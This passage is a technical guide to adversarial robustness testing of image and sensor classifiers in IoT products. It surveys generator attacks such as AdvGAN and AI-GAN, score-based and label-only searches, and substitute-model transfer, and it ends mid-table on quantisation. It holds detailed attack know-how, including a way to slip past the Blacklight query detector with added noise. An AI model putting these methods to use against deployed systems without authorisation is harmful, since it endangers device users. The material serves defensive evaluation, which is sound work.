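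The researchers used 10,000 training images to compute a pattern for each of six ImageNet classifiers, changing each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. The patterns fooled the classifiers on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images fooled the network on more than 30% of the new images, even though those 500 could include at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

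The patterns also worked on other networks. One made for the VGG-19 network changed at least 53% of the labels assigned by each of the other five. But all six networks were trained on the same collection of photographs, with the same 1,000 labels. Someone who buys a sealed camera may not know the training data or labels of the network inside it. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that most tests of this kind assume the attacker knows both.

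Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also retrained the most vulnerable network for five rounds on images that often contained universal perturbations. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network, which fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. Testing with the old perturbations would have shown only whether the network had learned to ignore them.

### AdvGAN

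A generator can do better than a universal pattern because it produces a different perturbation for each image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called AdvGAN, built from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones.

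AdvGAN's generator G reads an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The target model f stays fixed. To make f output a chosen class t, training adjusts the generator to minimise

L = E[ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t)] + α · L_GAN + β · E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)],

where E is the average over training images, and α and β are weights that the tester chooses. The first term is small when the target model outputs t. The last term penalises perturbations with an L2 size above c. The middle term comes from the discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is unaltered:

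L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))].

The discriminator raises this quantity by telling the two kinds of image apart, and the generator lowers it by making altered images look real.

The discriminator also made the attack stronger. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator's term. Removing that term and also using a simpler size penalty lowered the rate to 86.2%.

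AdvGAN needs the target's gradients to train its generator, but not to run it afterward. A tester without access to those gradients can train the generator on a substitute model that imitates the target. Xiao and colleagues trained the substitute in two ways. When it learned only from the target's outputs on ordinary images, the generator's success rates on two CIFAR-10 models were 10.3% and 13.3%. When it also learned from the target's outputs on the generator's latest images, the rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8%, but this method requires new queries to the target throughout training.

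AdvGAN was sometimes stronger than the iterative attacks of its time. In tests with full access to an adversarially trained digit classifier, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%, PGD to 93.66%, and a C&W-type optimisation attack to 91.69%. AdvGAN's main practical drawback was that each generator targeted only one class, so covering ten classes required ten generators.

### The parts of AI-GAN

Bai and colleagues proposed the generator AI-GAN (Attack-Inspired GAN) for testing IoT systems. It takes the target class t as a second input, so one generator G(x, t) covers all the classes. During training, t changes at random from image to image.

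The generator has an encoder, which compresses the image into a short list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features and the target class into a perturbation. The encoder first trains on its own, without labels. It learns to give similar features to two versions of the same image and different features to different images. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the features of two versions of one image, it minimises

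−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where sim measures similarity and τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss separates similar images from dissimilar ones. The encoder can then already extract useful features when the attack training begins, which Bai and colleagues credit with helping AI-GAN handle larger images and more classes.

The discriminator has two output heads. One estimates whether an image is clean or perturbed, and the other is trained to predict an image's correct class even after an attack has altered it. To make the second head more robust, AI-GAN trains it on images perturbed by a seven-step PGD attacker. The generator therefore has to fool both the target model and a second classifier that is being adversarially trained.

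Let xₚ = x + G(x, t) be the generator's image, xₐ the attacker's image and y the correct class. The score for telling clean images from perturbed ones is

L_S = E[log P(clean | x)] + E[log P(perturbed | xₚ)].

The discriminator maximises

L_S + E[log P_D(y | xₐ)] + E[log P_D(y | xₚ)],

and the generator maximises

E[log P_f(t | xₚ)] + E[log P_D(t | xₚ)] − L_S.

The discriminator is trained to assign xₚ to its correct class y, and the generator is trained to make both the discriminator and the target model f assign xₚ to t. In the experiments, the generator's objective for attacking f used a C&W-style margin between class scores instead of the logarithm.

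One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 256 images and choose a target class for each.
2. Let the generator perturb them, and update its weights using the target's and the discriminator's responses.
3. Run the PGD attacker on the same images.
4. Update the discriminator using the clean images and both sets of altered ones.

The target's weights never change. Each pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images includes 50,000 short PGD attacks, 50 times as many as a test on 1,000 images would need. The generator removes the need for iterative attacks only after it has been trained.

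### What AI-GAN achieved

Bai and colleagues tested AI-GAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-50 (50 ImageNet classes). The table shows the share of attacks that produced the chosen class.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Target model | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Model A | 99.14% | 96.04% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Model B | 98.50% | 94.95% |
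| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ResNet32 | 95.39% | 79.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide ResNet34 | 95.84% | 75.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | ResNet20 | 90.48% | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | ResNet32 | 87.76% | not tested |
| ImageNet-50 | 8/255 | ResNet18 | 92.9% | not tested |

These rates are high for targeted attacks, and it is impressive that one generator could steer images towards any of 100 classes. However, none of the models in the table had a defence, and AdvGAN was the only other attack with reported results in the tests with access to the model. Without results for PGD or C&W on the same models, nobody can tell how many failures the generator missed.

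Without access to the target's internals, PGD succeeded on 14.8% to 46.9% of attacks, far less often than AI-GAN. Like AdvGAN, AI-GAN was trained together with a substitute model that kept learning from the target's responses. An ordinary transfer attack lacks that advantage because it prepares its images on a fixed substitute.

AI-GAN and AdvGAN were about equally strong. Bai and colleagues list AdvGAN's success without access as 81.8% on the ResNet and 78.5% on the Wide ResNet, but Xiao and colleagues had reported them the other way round. If the columns were swapped by mistake, AI-GAN was about one percentage point ahead on the ResNet and six behind on the Wide ResNet. AI-GAN's clearest improvement is that it needs one generator instead of ten.

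### Success rates no better than doing nothing

Bai and colleagues also tested AI-GAN on adversarially trained models and reported that it beat the other attacks in most cases. All the attacks were prepared on undefended versions of the models, so the experiment measures whether they transfer to a defended model, not how robust that model is to a direct attack. Croce and Hein attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model directly, using its gradients, and made it misclassify about half of the images it had classified correctly.

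On the six defended CIFAR-10 models, AI-GAN's success rates ranged from 9.57% to 12.48%, with an average of 10.6%. For comparison, if the target class is drawn at random from all ten classes, an unaltered image has a 10% chance of matching the target, whatever label the model gives it.

If the tester never targets the correct class, an unaltered image counts as a success only when the model misclassifies it as the target class. With clean accuracy a, the average success rate for unaltered images is then (1 − a)/9, or 1.1% for a model that is 90% accurate. A success rate of 10% would be a real but small effect under this rule.

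It is unclear which rule applies for choosing the target class. An earlier version of the work, *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), describes drawing the target from all classes during training. The 2021 version excludes the correct class, yet reports the same success rates on defended models.

The results without access to the target model suggest that the tests included the correct class as a possible target class. In those results, the C&W attack scored between 10.01% and 10.32% on all four models. C&W makes the smallest change that fools the substitute model, and such a change often has no effect on another model. An attack that did nothing would score about 10% if the target class were drawn from all ten classes. If the tests did include the correct class, AI-GAN had almost no effect on most of the defended CIFAR-10 models.

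The comparison with other attacks may also mix scoring rules. On one defended model, C&W scored 0.00% and AI-GAN 9.91%, but an attack is unlikely to score zero if unaltered images score 10%. On MNIST, the figures for FGSM, C&W and AdvGAN match those Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, apart from rounding, so the table probably combines separate experiments. Testers can avoid this confusion by scoring the unaltered images the same way and reporting that rate beside the attack's.

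### How many attacks repay the training

The evidence for AI-GAN's efficiency is a comparison of the time each method takes to produce 1,000 attacks. Bai and colleagues list less than 0.01 seconds for AI-GAN and AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds for FGSM, 0.7 seconds for PGD and more than three hours for C&W. None of the tests ran on an IoT device. The times for FGSM, C&W and AdvGAN are identical to those in the 2018 AdvGAN paper, so the five figures may not come from the same computer.

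The times also leave out training. A generator saves time overall only after a certain number of attacks:

break-even number = training time ÷ (time per iterative attack − time per generated attack).

PGD takes 0.0007 seconds per image and a trained generator takes up to 0.00001, so the generator saves about 0.00069 seconds per attack. If training takes one hour, or 3,600 seconds, the generator makes up that time after about 5 million attacks (3,600 ÷ 0.00069). Compared with C&W, which takes 10.8 seconds or more per image, it does so after about 330.

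These two answers differ so much because the methods run for very different numbers of steps. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), a C&W attack with up to 90,000 steps took 1,793 seconds, about half an hour, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, a longer C&W run took 55 hours for 500 images, and 10,000-step PGD took 18 hours. The table converts all the times to 1,000 images. The hardware varied, so the times are only roughly comparable.

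| Iterative attack | Time for 1,000 images | Attacks needed to repay one hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.06 s | 72 million |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.7 s | 5 million |
| DDN, 100 steps | 4.7 s | 770,000 |
| C&W, up to 90,000 steps | 30 min | 2,000 |
| C&W, as listed by Bai and colleagues | over 3 h | 330 |
| PGD, 10,000 steps | 36 h | 28 |
| C&W, longest run | 110 h | 9 |

The DDN attack (decoupled direction and norm) shows why a slow C&W run is a poor standard of comparison. Like C&W, it looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It shrinks the perturbation by 5% when the image fools the model and enlarges it by 5% when it does not, whereas C&W searches for a constant that balances size against success. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of DDN found slightly smaller changes than the half-hour C&W run, in about 1/380 of the time. A tester who found C&W too slow could switch to DDN without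 training anything.

Training may also take longer than an hour. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) needed just under 2.5 hours on average to train a generator on 4,000 images in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*. The generator in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) took about four hours on one graphics card, and up to 25. The break-even number rises in proportion to training time, so a generator trained for four hours would need about 21 million attacks to break even with PGD.

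The manufacturer in the earlier example has six model versions and 12 releases, which makes 72 models if every release changes the weights. It tests each model on 1,000 images. Training a generator for each model would take an hour, or 72 hours in total. Running 20-step PGD on all 72,000 images would take 50 seconds, and the thorough test with 8,000 passes per image would take 16 hours. Even compared with the thorough test, a generator would save time only after attacking about 4,500 images.

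A generator saves less computation when the target model is small, because its "one pass" is through the generator rather than the target. The generator of Awad and colleagues has about 8 million weights, while a 325 KB person detector has room for only about a third of a million 8-bit weights. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one pass through this generator would take as long as 24 passes through the detector, which is more than half of a 20-step PGD run. The true ratio depends on the architecture, but a microcontroller model could be so small that a generator never saves enough computation to make up for its training.

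### PAR-AdvGAN and larger targets

A single-pass generator can't check whether its perturbation has worked and correct it. Running AdvGAN repeatedly on its own output does not solve this, because it treats each altered image as a new one and the perturbation keeps growing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, trained a generator to work in several steps. At each step it reads both the current image and the original x₀:

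xᵗ = clip(xᵗ⁻¹ + G(xᵗ⁻¹, x₀)).

Clipping keeps the result within the allowed range. The training loss penalises both the size of each step and the total distance from x₀.

The researchers made adversarial images on one ImageNet classifier and tested them on others. With images made on Inception-v3 and perturbations of similar size, PAR-AdvGAN fooled seven other networks on 55.6% of images on average, compared with 31.0% for AdvGAN and 38.3% for the best gradient attack tested. The advantage was less consistent in other settings. With another source network and the largest perturbations, AdvGAN reached 73.7%, while PAR-AdvGAN and the best gradient attack both reached 57.2%.

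Better-tuned gradient attacks may also close the gap. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compared several earlier generators with an iterative attack that combined several known improvements. All of them used the same network to craft images at ε = 8/255, and the iterative attack did significantly better.

PAR-AdvGAN's speed is more relevant to how long evaluation takes. The table shows how many images per second each method processed on the same type of graphics card.

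| Network attacked | FGSM | PGD | PAR-AdvGAN | Break-even against PGD, for one hour of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 176.5 | 5.5 | 335.5 | 20,000 attacks |
| Inception-v4 | 116.7 | 3.3 | 291.3 | 12,000 attacks |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.1 | 2.1 | 332.8 | 7,600 attacks |

PGD slows down as the target gets larger, while the generator's speed hardly changes. The break-even numbers are therefore hundreds of times lower than the 5 million calculated from AI-GAN's timings. They are based on an assumed training time of one hour, because Zhang and colleagues report 60 rounds but not how long these took. A generator makes more sense for a large network on a server that analyses camera footage than for a small one inside the camera.

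These speeds also affect whether an attack can work on live video. At 30 frames a second, each frame lasts about 33 milliseconds. On Inception-v3, PGD took about 180 milliseconds per image and PAR-AdvGAN took three. If an attacker had tapped a camera's wiring and had hardware as fast as the researchers' graphics card, they could therefore alter the video in real time with a generator but not with that version of PGD.

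### GENADA and sensor-like data

Many IoT devices process sequences of readings instead of images. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) tested attack generators on three two-class datasets of such sequences: PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (light spectra of fruit purée). Each sequence has between 144 and 235 values, far fewer than a photograph.

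GENADA's generator learns to make a fixed target model output the wrong class. During training, the perturbation is

δ = ε · tanh(G(x)),

which keeps every change between −ε and +ε and lets gradients flow back to the generator. After training, the sign function replaces tanh, so every value moves by the full ε in one direction or the other. An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator several times with smaller changes.

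The comparison attack was iterative FGSM, which takes ten small gradient steps and is almost the same as PGD. The table gives fooling rates for three types of target model: LSTM, which processes a sequence in order; PatchTST, a transformer; and ResCNN, a convolutional network.

| Data and target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
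| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

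Iterative FGSM fooled the model more often than either generator in six of the nine cases. The comparison even favours the generators, because Baronov and colleagues tried several generator architectures and the table shows the best result for each case. In one of the three cases that a generator won, Strawberry with ResCNN, the difference is one or two of the 370 test sequences.

The first row is the most useful for a tester. Ten gradient steps fooled the LSTM less often than one step did, which suggests that its gradients were misleading or the step size was wrong. iGENADA fooled it on 67.4% of sequences. A tester who used only iterative FGSM would have greatly overestimated this model's robustness.

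Training took more computation than it saved on data sets this small. GunPoint has 50 training and 150 test sequences. Iterative FGSM needs 20 passes through the target for each test sequence, or 3,000 in total. Training single-step GENADA for 100 rounds needs one forward and one backward pass per sequence per round, or 10,000 passes through the target, plus passes through the generator. Baronov and colleagues found that the attacks typically stopped improving after 10 to 100 rounds.

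The generator can also be trained with less use of the target's gradients. Iterative FGSM attacks each training sequence once, and the generator then learns to copy the stored perturbations without using the gradients again. On Strawberry, which has 613 training sequences, copying worked nearly as well as the original attack, but it was less reliable on the two smaller data sets. This method suits a tester who has access to the gradients for only a short time. However, a perfect copy would have every weakness of the original attack, including its poor result on the LSTM.

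A theorem in the same work limits how far a generator can fall short of the best possible attack. Under its assumptions, the average shortfall in the loss is at most

(L/2)η² + g²/(2μ),

where η is how closely the best generator of this kind can match the ideal perturbations and g is the size of the gradient that remains when training stops. L measures how quickly the target's gradients change, and μ how steeply the training objective improves away from its best value. The bound shows that both a better architecture and longer training can help. But a tester doesn't know η or μ for a real network, so the theorem can't turn a generator's result into a guaranteed robustness figure.

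### When to retrain a generator, and where to use one

A generator learns the weaknesses of one model at one budget, on inputs like its training data. The tester should expect to retrain it after any change to the model's weights, precision or image processing, and for a new budget or a very different setting, such as night-time images.

An old generator may still work on a slightly changed model. To check, the tester can run both the generator and PGD on about 200 images. If PGD fools the model on many images where the generator fails, the generator needs retraining. A drop in the old generator's success rate does not by itself show that the new model is more robust, since the model may have different weaknesses.

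Generators are best suited to repeated screening, where the tester wants to find some failures quickly among many inputs. For instance, a developer could run the same generator every night on new recordings to see which scenes are easiest to attack. Even then, the time saved can be modest. At the speeds reported for AI-GAN, PGD would take just under two hours to attack 10 million frames, while a generator would take about one hour, nearly all of it for training.

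Generators save hardly any time when the images have to go through a physical device. At four queries a second, each query takes 250 milliseconds, so it makes little difference whether the workstation prepared the image in 0.7 milliseconds or 0.01. If the tester can't access the model's gradients, training the generator also requires queries. Submitting 50,000 altered images once would take about three and a half hours, and AdvGAN's more successful method requires submitting new ones in every round of training.

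The final robustness figure should not come from a generator alone, because its output does not show how many failures it missed. A generator can still be useful in an attack ensemble with PGD and a gradient-free attack, especially if the gradient attacks behave oddly, as they did on the PowerCons LSTM.

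## Testing a model through its outputs alone

Gradient attacks and verifiers need the model's weights, which an outside laboratory or the buyer of a ready-made camera module may never receive. A supplier may also deliver the network as a compiled program that accepts an image and returns an answer but can't compute gradients. In either case, testers have to submit altered images and work from the scores or labels the model returns.

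Such a test can be fast if the compiled program runs on a workstation. At 10,000 queries a second, a million queries take under two minutes, compared with almost three days on a device that answers four a second.

### The tester's access and the attacker's

A manufacturer that has the weights but tests only through the outputs, because it expects attackers to see nothing else, may underestimate what they can do after the product ships. An attacker can buy the device and query it for months, extract the weights from its memory, or wait for a better attack to appear. The score on a label-only test also depends on both how fragile the model is and how well the test searches for adversarial inputs, and the manufacturer can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

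Testing should therefore start by using gradients to look for failures. A separate test with a label-only attack can then measure how many queries an outsider would need today to make the model fail.

In a paper on AI audits in general, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that access to the weights allows stronger attacks, and that auditors must disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a compatible position. It defends output-only access as the minimum for any audit, because the evidence comes from the actual system and matches its behaviour in use. A laboratory that had access only to outputs should report this and the query limit beside its robust accuracy.

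### Searching with class scores

A tester who can read the scores can estimate the gradient by nudging the input and watching how the scores respond. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. Let F be the quantity the attack wants to reduce, such as the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. For the i-th input value,

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

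where h is a small number and eᵢ changes only that one value. Each value takes two queries. A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so one full gradient estimate takes 6,144 queries. With the weights, the exact gradient takes two passes. At four queries a second the estimate takes 26 minutes, and 20 steps of PGD would take eight and a half hours for a single image. For the larger images that the Inception-v3 network reads, Chen and colleagues put one estimate at 536,406 queries.

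ZOO avoids the full estimate by updating one value, or a small batch, as soon as it has measured the slopes for those values. It also searches a coarse version of the perturbation before a finer one, and starts with the pixels that seem to matter most. With these shortcuts, it was about as effective as the C&W attack. It still relies on small differences between scores, which a device may round away. The lift panel's score is a whole number between −127 and +127, so a slight change to one pixel will often leave the score unchanged, and the estimated slope will be zero.

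*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. It first shifts each one-pixel-wide column of the image by +ε or −ε at random. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change to +ε or −ε throughout it (separately for each colour), and submits the result. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise. Each attempt takes one query. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, which would be 21 pixels a side on the lift panel's frames, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

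The shape matters because image networks usually begin with small square filters, and a square patch fully covers more of them than scattered pixels or a long strip. On a ResNet-50 network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with other rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

With ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on no more than 0.3% of the images that three ImageNet networks had classified correctly. Successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the random stripes the attack starts with were usually enough.

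A manufacturer that holds the weights also has a reason to run Square Attack, because misleading gradients do not affect it. In one test on a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained against L∞ perturbations, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy at 36.0% under an L2 budget of 2.5, while a single run of Square Attack lowered it to 2.4%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason.

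### Searching with labels alone

A label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different labels. A tester who sees only labels therefore learns nothing from most small changes to a correctly classified image. For this reason, many label-only attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from random noise. At each step, it moves slightly in a random direction while staying the same distance from the original image, then takes a small step towards the original. If the label becomes correct, it undoes the move. If far fewer than half of the random moves keep the wrong label, it shortens them. The attack thus follows the boundary to a point near the original image.

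On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than the C&W attack, but it took 1.2 million forward passes per image, while C&W took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. At four queries a second, the Boundary Attack would need three and a half days for one image. Brendel and colleagues point out that it needs far fewer queries if the tester only wants a change too small to notice.

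GeoDA reduces the number of queries by assuming that the boundary is almost flat near the image. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, first find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. From there they try N small random changes ηᵢ and compute

w = (1/N) Σ ρᵢηᵢ,

where ρᵢ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, towards the wrong label.

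Suppose an image has only two pixels. The changes (3, 1) and (1, −2) give a wrong label, and (−2, 1) gives the right one. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives w = (6, −2), so the attack should brighten the first pixel and darken the second. Under an L∞ budget, GeoDA uses only the signs of w, as FGSM does with the true gradient. It searches along that direction for the smallest change that alters the label. This gives a new point on the boundary, and GeoDA repeats the procedure.

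How well GeoDA works depends on the network. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with HopSkipJump, another label-only attack that estimates the boundary's direction. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, the average L2 perturbation was 20.1 for GeoDA and 44.5 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries on a Swin Transformer, it was 19.1 for GeoDA and 10.6 for HopSkipJump.

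These attacks start with an adversarial image, but they succeed only when the change from the original image fits within ε. If the tester stops too early, the image counts as robust. A tester should therefore plot the size of the change against the number of queries. If the change is still shrinking when the queries run out, the robust accuracy mostly reflects the query limit.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar attack specifically for IoT devices in *Toward Evaluating the Reliability of Deep-Neural-Network-Based IoT Devices*. They argued that gradient attacks often miss the most effective adversarial examples and so give an inaccurate picture of adversarial training. Their non-gradient attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Its success rate was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of the leading attacks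 they compared it with.

One proposed criterion combines attack success rate with accuracy to measure how well adversarial training has worked. Any such combined figure can hide a difference that matters to a buyer. Robust accuracy, for instance, equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate). A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% success rate scores 45%, and so does one with 60% and 25%, although the second gets four times as many ordinary images wrong. The attack proposed with the criterion is now mainly of historical interest, because AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free search and newer label-only attacks need few queries.

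### How few queries a label-only attack now needs

An L∞ attack usually moves every pixel by the full ε, so it only has to choose plus or minus for each one. RayS, a label-only attack from 2020, starts with a plus for every pixel. It flips the signs in large blocks, then in smaller ones, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance to the decision boundary.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which improves on the starting point. Without any queries, it generates noise that is strongest at the spatial frequencies where the image varies most, because networks tend to be sensitive to them, and takes the signs of that noise. It then flips groups of neighbouring pixels that have the same sign, instead of fixed blocks. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack fooled a ResNet-50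 at ε = 0.05. ADBA is a more recent refinement of RayS.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

With a limit of 100 queries, a tester using RayS would have reported that the network withstood 75% of the attacks. DPAttack lowers that figure to 34% on the same network. A manufacturer therefore has good reason not to base its robustness figure on whichever label-only attack is current.

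Hiding the scores also gave this kind of network little protection. With a limit of 3,000 queries, DPAttack fooled it on every image, using 180 queries on average. Square Attack, which uses the scores, took 73 on a ResNet-50 at the same ε, though on different images. DPAttack fooled four commercial image-labelling services on 75% to 100% of images, with about 20 queries each.

Adversarially trained networks resisted the attack better. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% of images for one CIFAR-10 network and 48.5% for one ImageNet network. Label-only results can't show how much of this resistance is real robustness and how much is because the search needed more queries.

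Forcing one particular wrong label takes more queries than forcing any wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a picture that the model already assigns to the desired class. The attack rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to this picture, subtracts the image under attack, and uses the signs of the difference as a direction. It tests each direction with a single query. Once a direction reaches the desired class, the attack refines it by flipping the signs in blocks, as RayS does. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of images within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000, compared with 14.1% and 69.5% for the best of five other attacks. On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on only 5.7% within 5,000 queries. Each attack aimed at just one of the nine wrong classes, so this result doesn't imply a robust accuracy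 of 94.3%.

Some products try to detect attacks by looking for long series of similar queries. Blacklight, one such defence, detected the original DPAttack in more than three-quarters of cases. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the queries, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and 43% of them succeeded within 100 queries. A laboratory should ask the manufacturer to switch off such detectors and any lockouts for the main test, then test them separately, because a blocked query may be mistaken for evidence that the model is robust.

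### Substitute models and transfer

A tester with many images to attack can spend most of the queries in advance. The tester trains a substitute model to imitate the target, attacks the substitute with gradients on a workstation, and submits each finished image to the target once. If training takes S queries, n images need

queries = S + n.

A direct search that takes q queries per image needs n × q queries for n images. If training a substitute model takes S = 50,000 queries and q = 180, the substitute takes fewer queries than direct search once n exceeds about 280.

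Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to train a substitute without a large labelled dataset. For a digit reader, the tester might start with ten images of each digit and do the following:

1. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train the substitute on those labels.
3. Shift each image a little in the direction that most affects the substitute's score for its label, using the substitute's gradient.
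4. Add the shifted images to the set and repeat.

The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 3,200 after five. The third step concentrates queries where the substitute's output changes quickly, which helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried using random noise to choose new images, but the substitutes failed to learn from them.

A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made this way. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, after 800 queries to each. Brendel and colleagues cautioned in 2017 that the method suited simple data such as handwritten digits and that nobody had yet shown it to work on more varied photographs. AdvGAN's substitute later worked well on CIFAR-10, but only with new queries to the target model throughout training.

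The table compares the time needed to test 1,000 images on a device that answers four queries a second. The figures for Square Attack, DPAttack and the Boundary Attack come from ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, so they are only a rough guide to a small IoT model.

| Method | What the tester reads | Queries for 1,000 images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, 50,000 training queries | Labels | 51,000 | 3.5 hours |
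| Square Attack | Scores | 73,000 | 5 hours |
| DPAttack | Labels | 180,000 | 12.5 hours |
| One full gradient estimate per 32 × 32 colour image | Scores | 6.1 million | 18 days |
| Boundary Attack, run until it stops improving | Labels | 1.2 billion | 9.5 years |

The times for Square Attack and DPAttack are based on the assumption that nearly every attack succeeds. A failed attack uses every query allowed for that image. If 400 of the 1,000 images withstand 10,000 queries each, they alone take more than 11 days. A robust model therefore takes much longer to test with these attacks than a fragile one, whereas the substitute method takes the same time for both.

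Testers can also combine the two approaches by using a substitute's gradient to guide a direct search. On Inception-v4, the attack by Xu and colleagues reduced the average perturbation to an L2 size of 9.3 after 10,000 queries without a substitute, and to 9.9 after 2,000 queries with two substitutes. The choice of substitute made a large difference on the Swin Transformer. After 2,000 queries, the average size was 41.9 with no substitute, 29.3 with a ResNet-50, and 12.7 with both the ResNet-50 and ConViT, a network more like the target.

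Each adversarial image that transfers is a proven failure of the target. A low transfer rate is only weak evidence of robustness, because the tester attacked a different model. The substitute may have learned decision boundaries that differ from the target's, or the attack may have exploited a quirk that only the substitute has. The target could still have adversarial examples near every image.

The rate also depends on how the substitute was trained. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared 36 models and found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinary models. Two laboratories could therefore test the same camera with the same attack and report different transfer rates. A manufacturer can also train a model to resist transferred attacks by including adversarial examples from several other models in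 the training set. Brendel and colleagues note that this defence stopped nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition, but it gives no assurance against a direct search.

A tester who finds a low transfer rate should first check that the images fool the substitute itself, and that the substitute and the target usually classify unaltered images the same way. The tester should then try a substitute with a different architecture, preferably an adversarially trained one, and run a direct attack on about 50 images. If only 5% of the transferred images work but the direct attack succeeds on 30 of the 50, the low transfer rate is due to the substitute and is almost no evidence that the product is robust.

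## Testing the compressed model that runs on the device

A manufacturer usually trains a network in 32-bit floating-point numbers and converts it to 8-bit integers for the device. Gradient attacks work on the floating-point version, which is not the one customers receive. The tester has to find out whether the conversion made the model more robust or only harder to attack with gradients, and to what extent simulation on a workstation can replace tests on the chip.

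### How rounding erases or enlarges a small change

Quantisation stores a real number x as the integer

q = round(x/s) + z,

where the scale s is the size of one step and the zero point z is the integer that represents zero. Later calculations treat q as the value s(q − z). With 8 bits, q can take 256 values. If a layer's outputs range from 0 to 25.5, then s = 0.1 and z = 0 cover the range exactly.

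Suppose that an attack raises two of these outputs by 0.02 each.

| Original value | Rounded | Value under attack | Rounded | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
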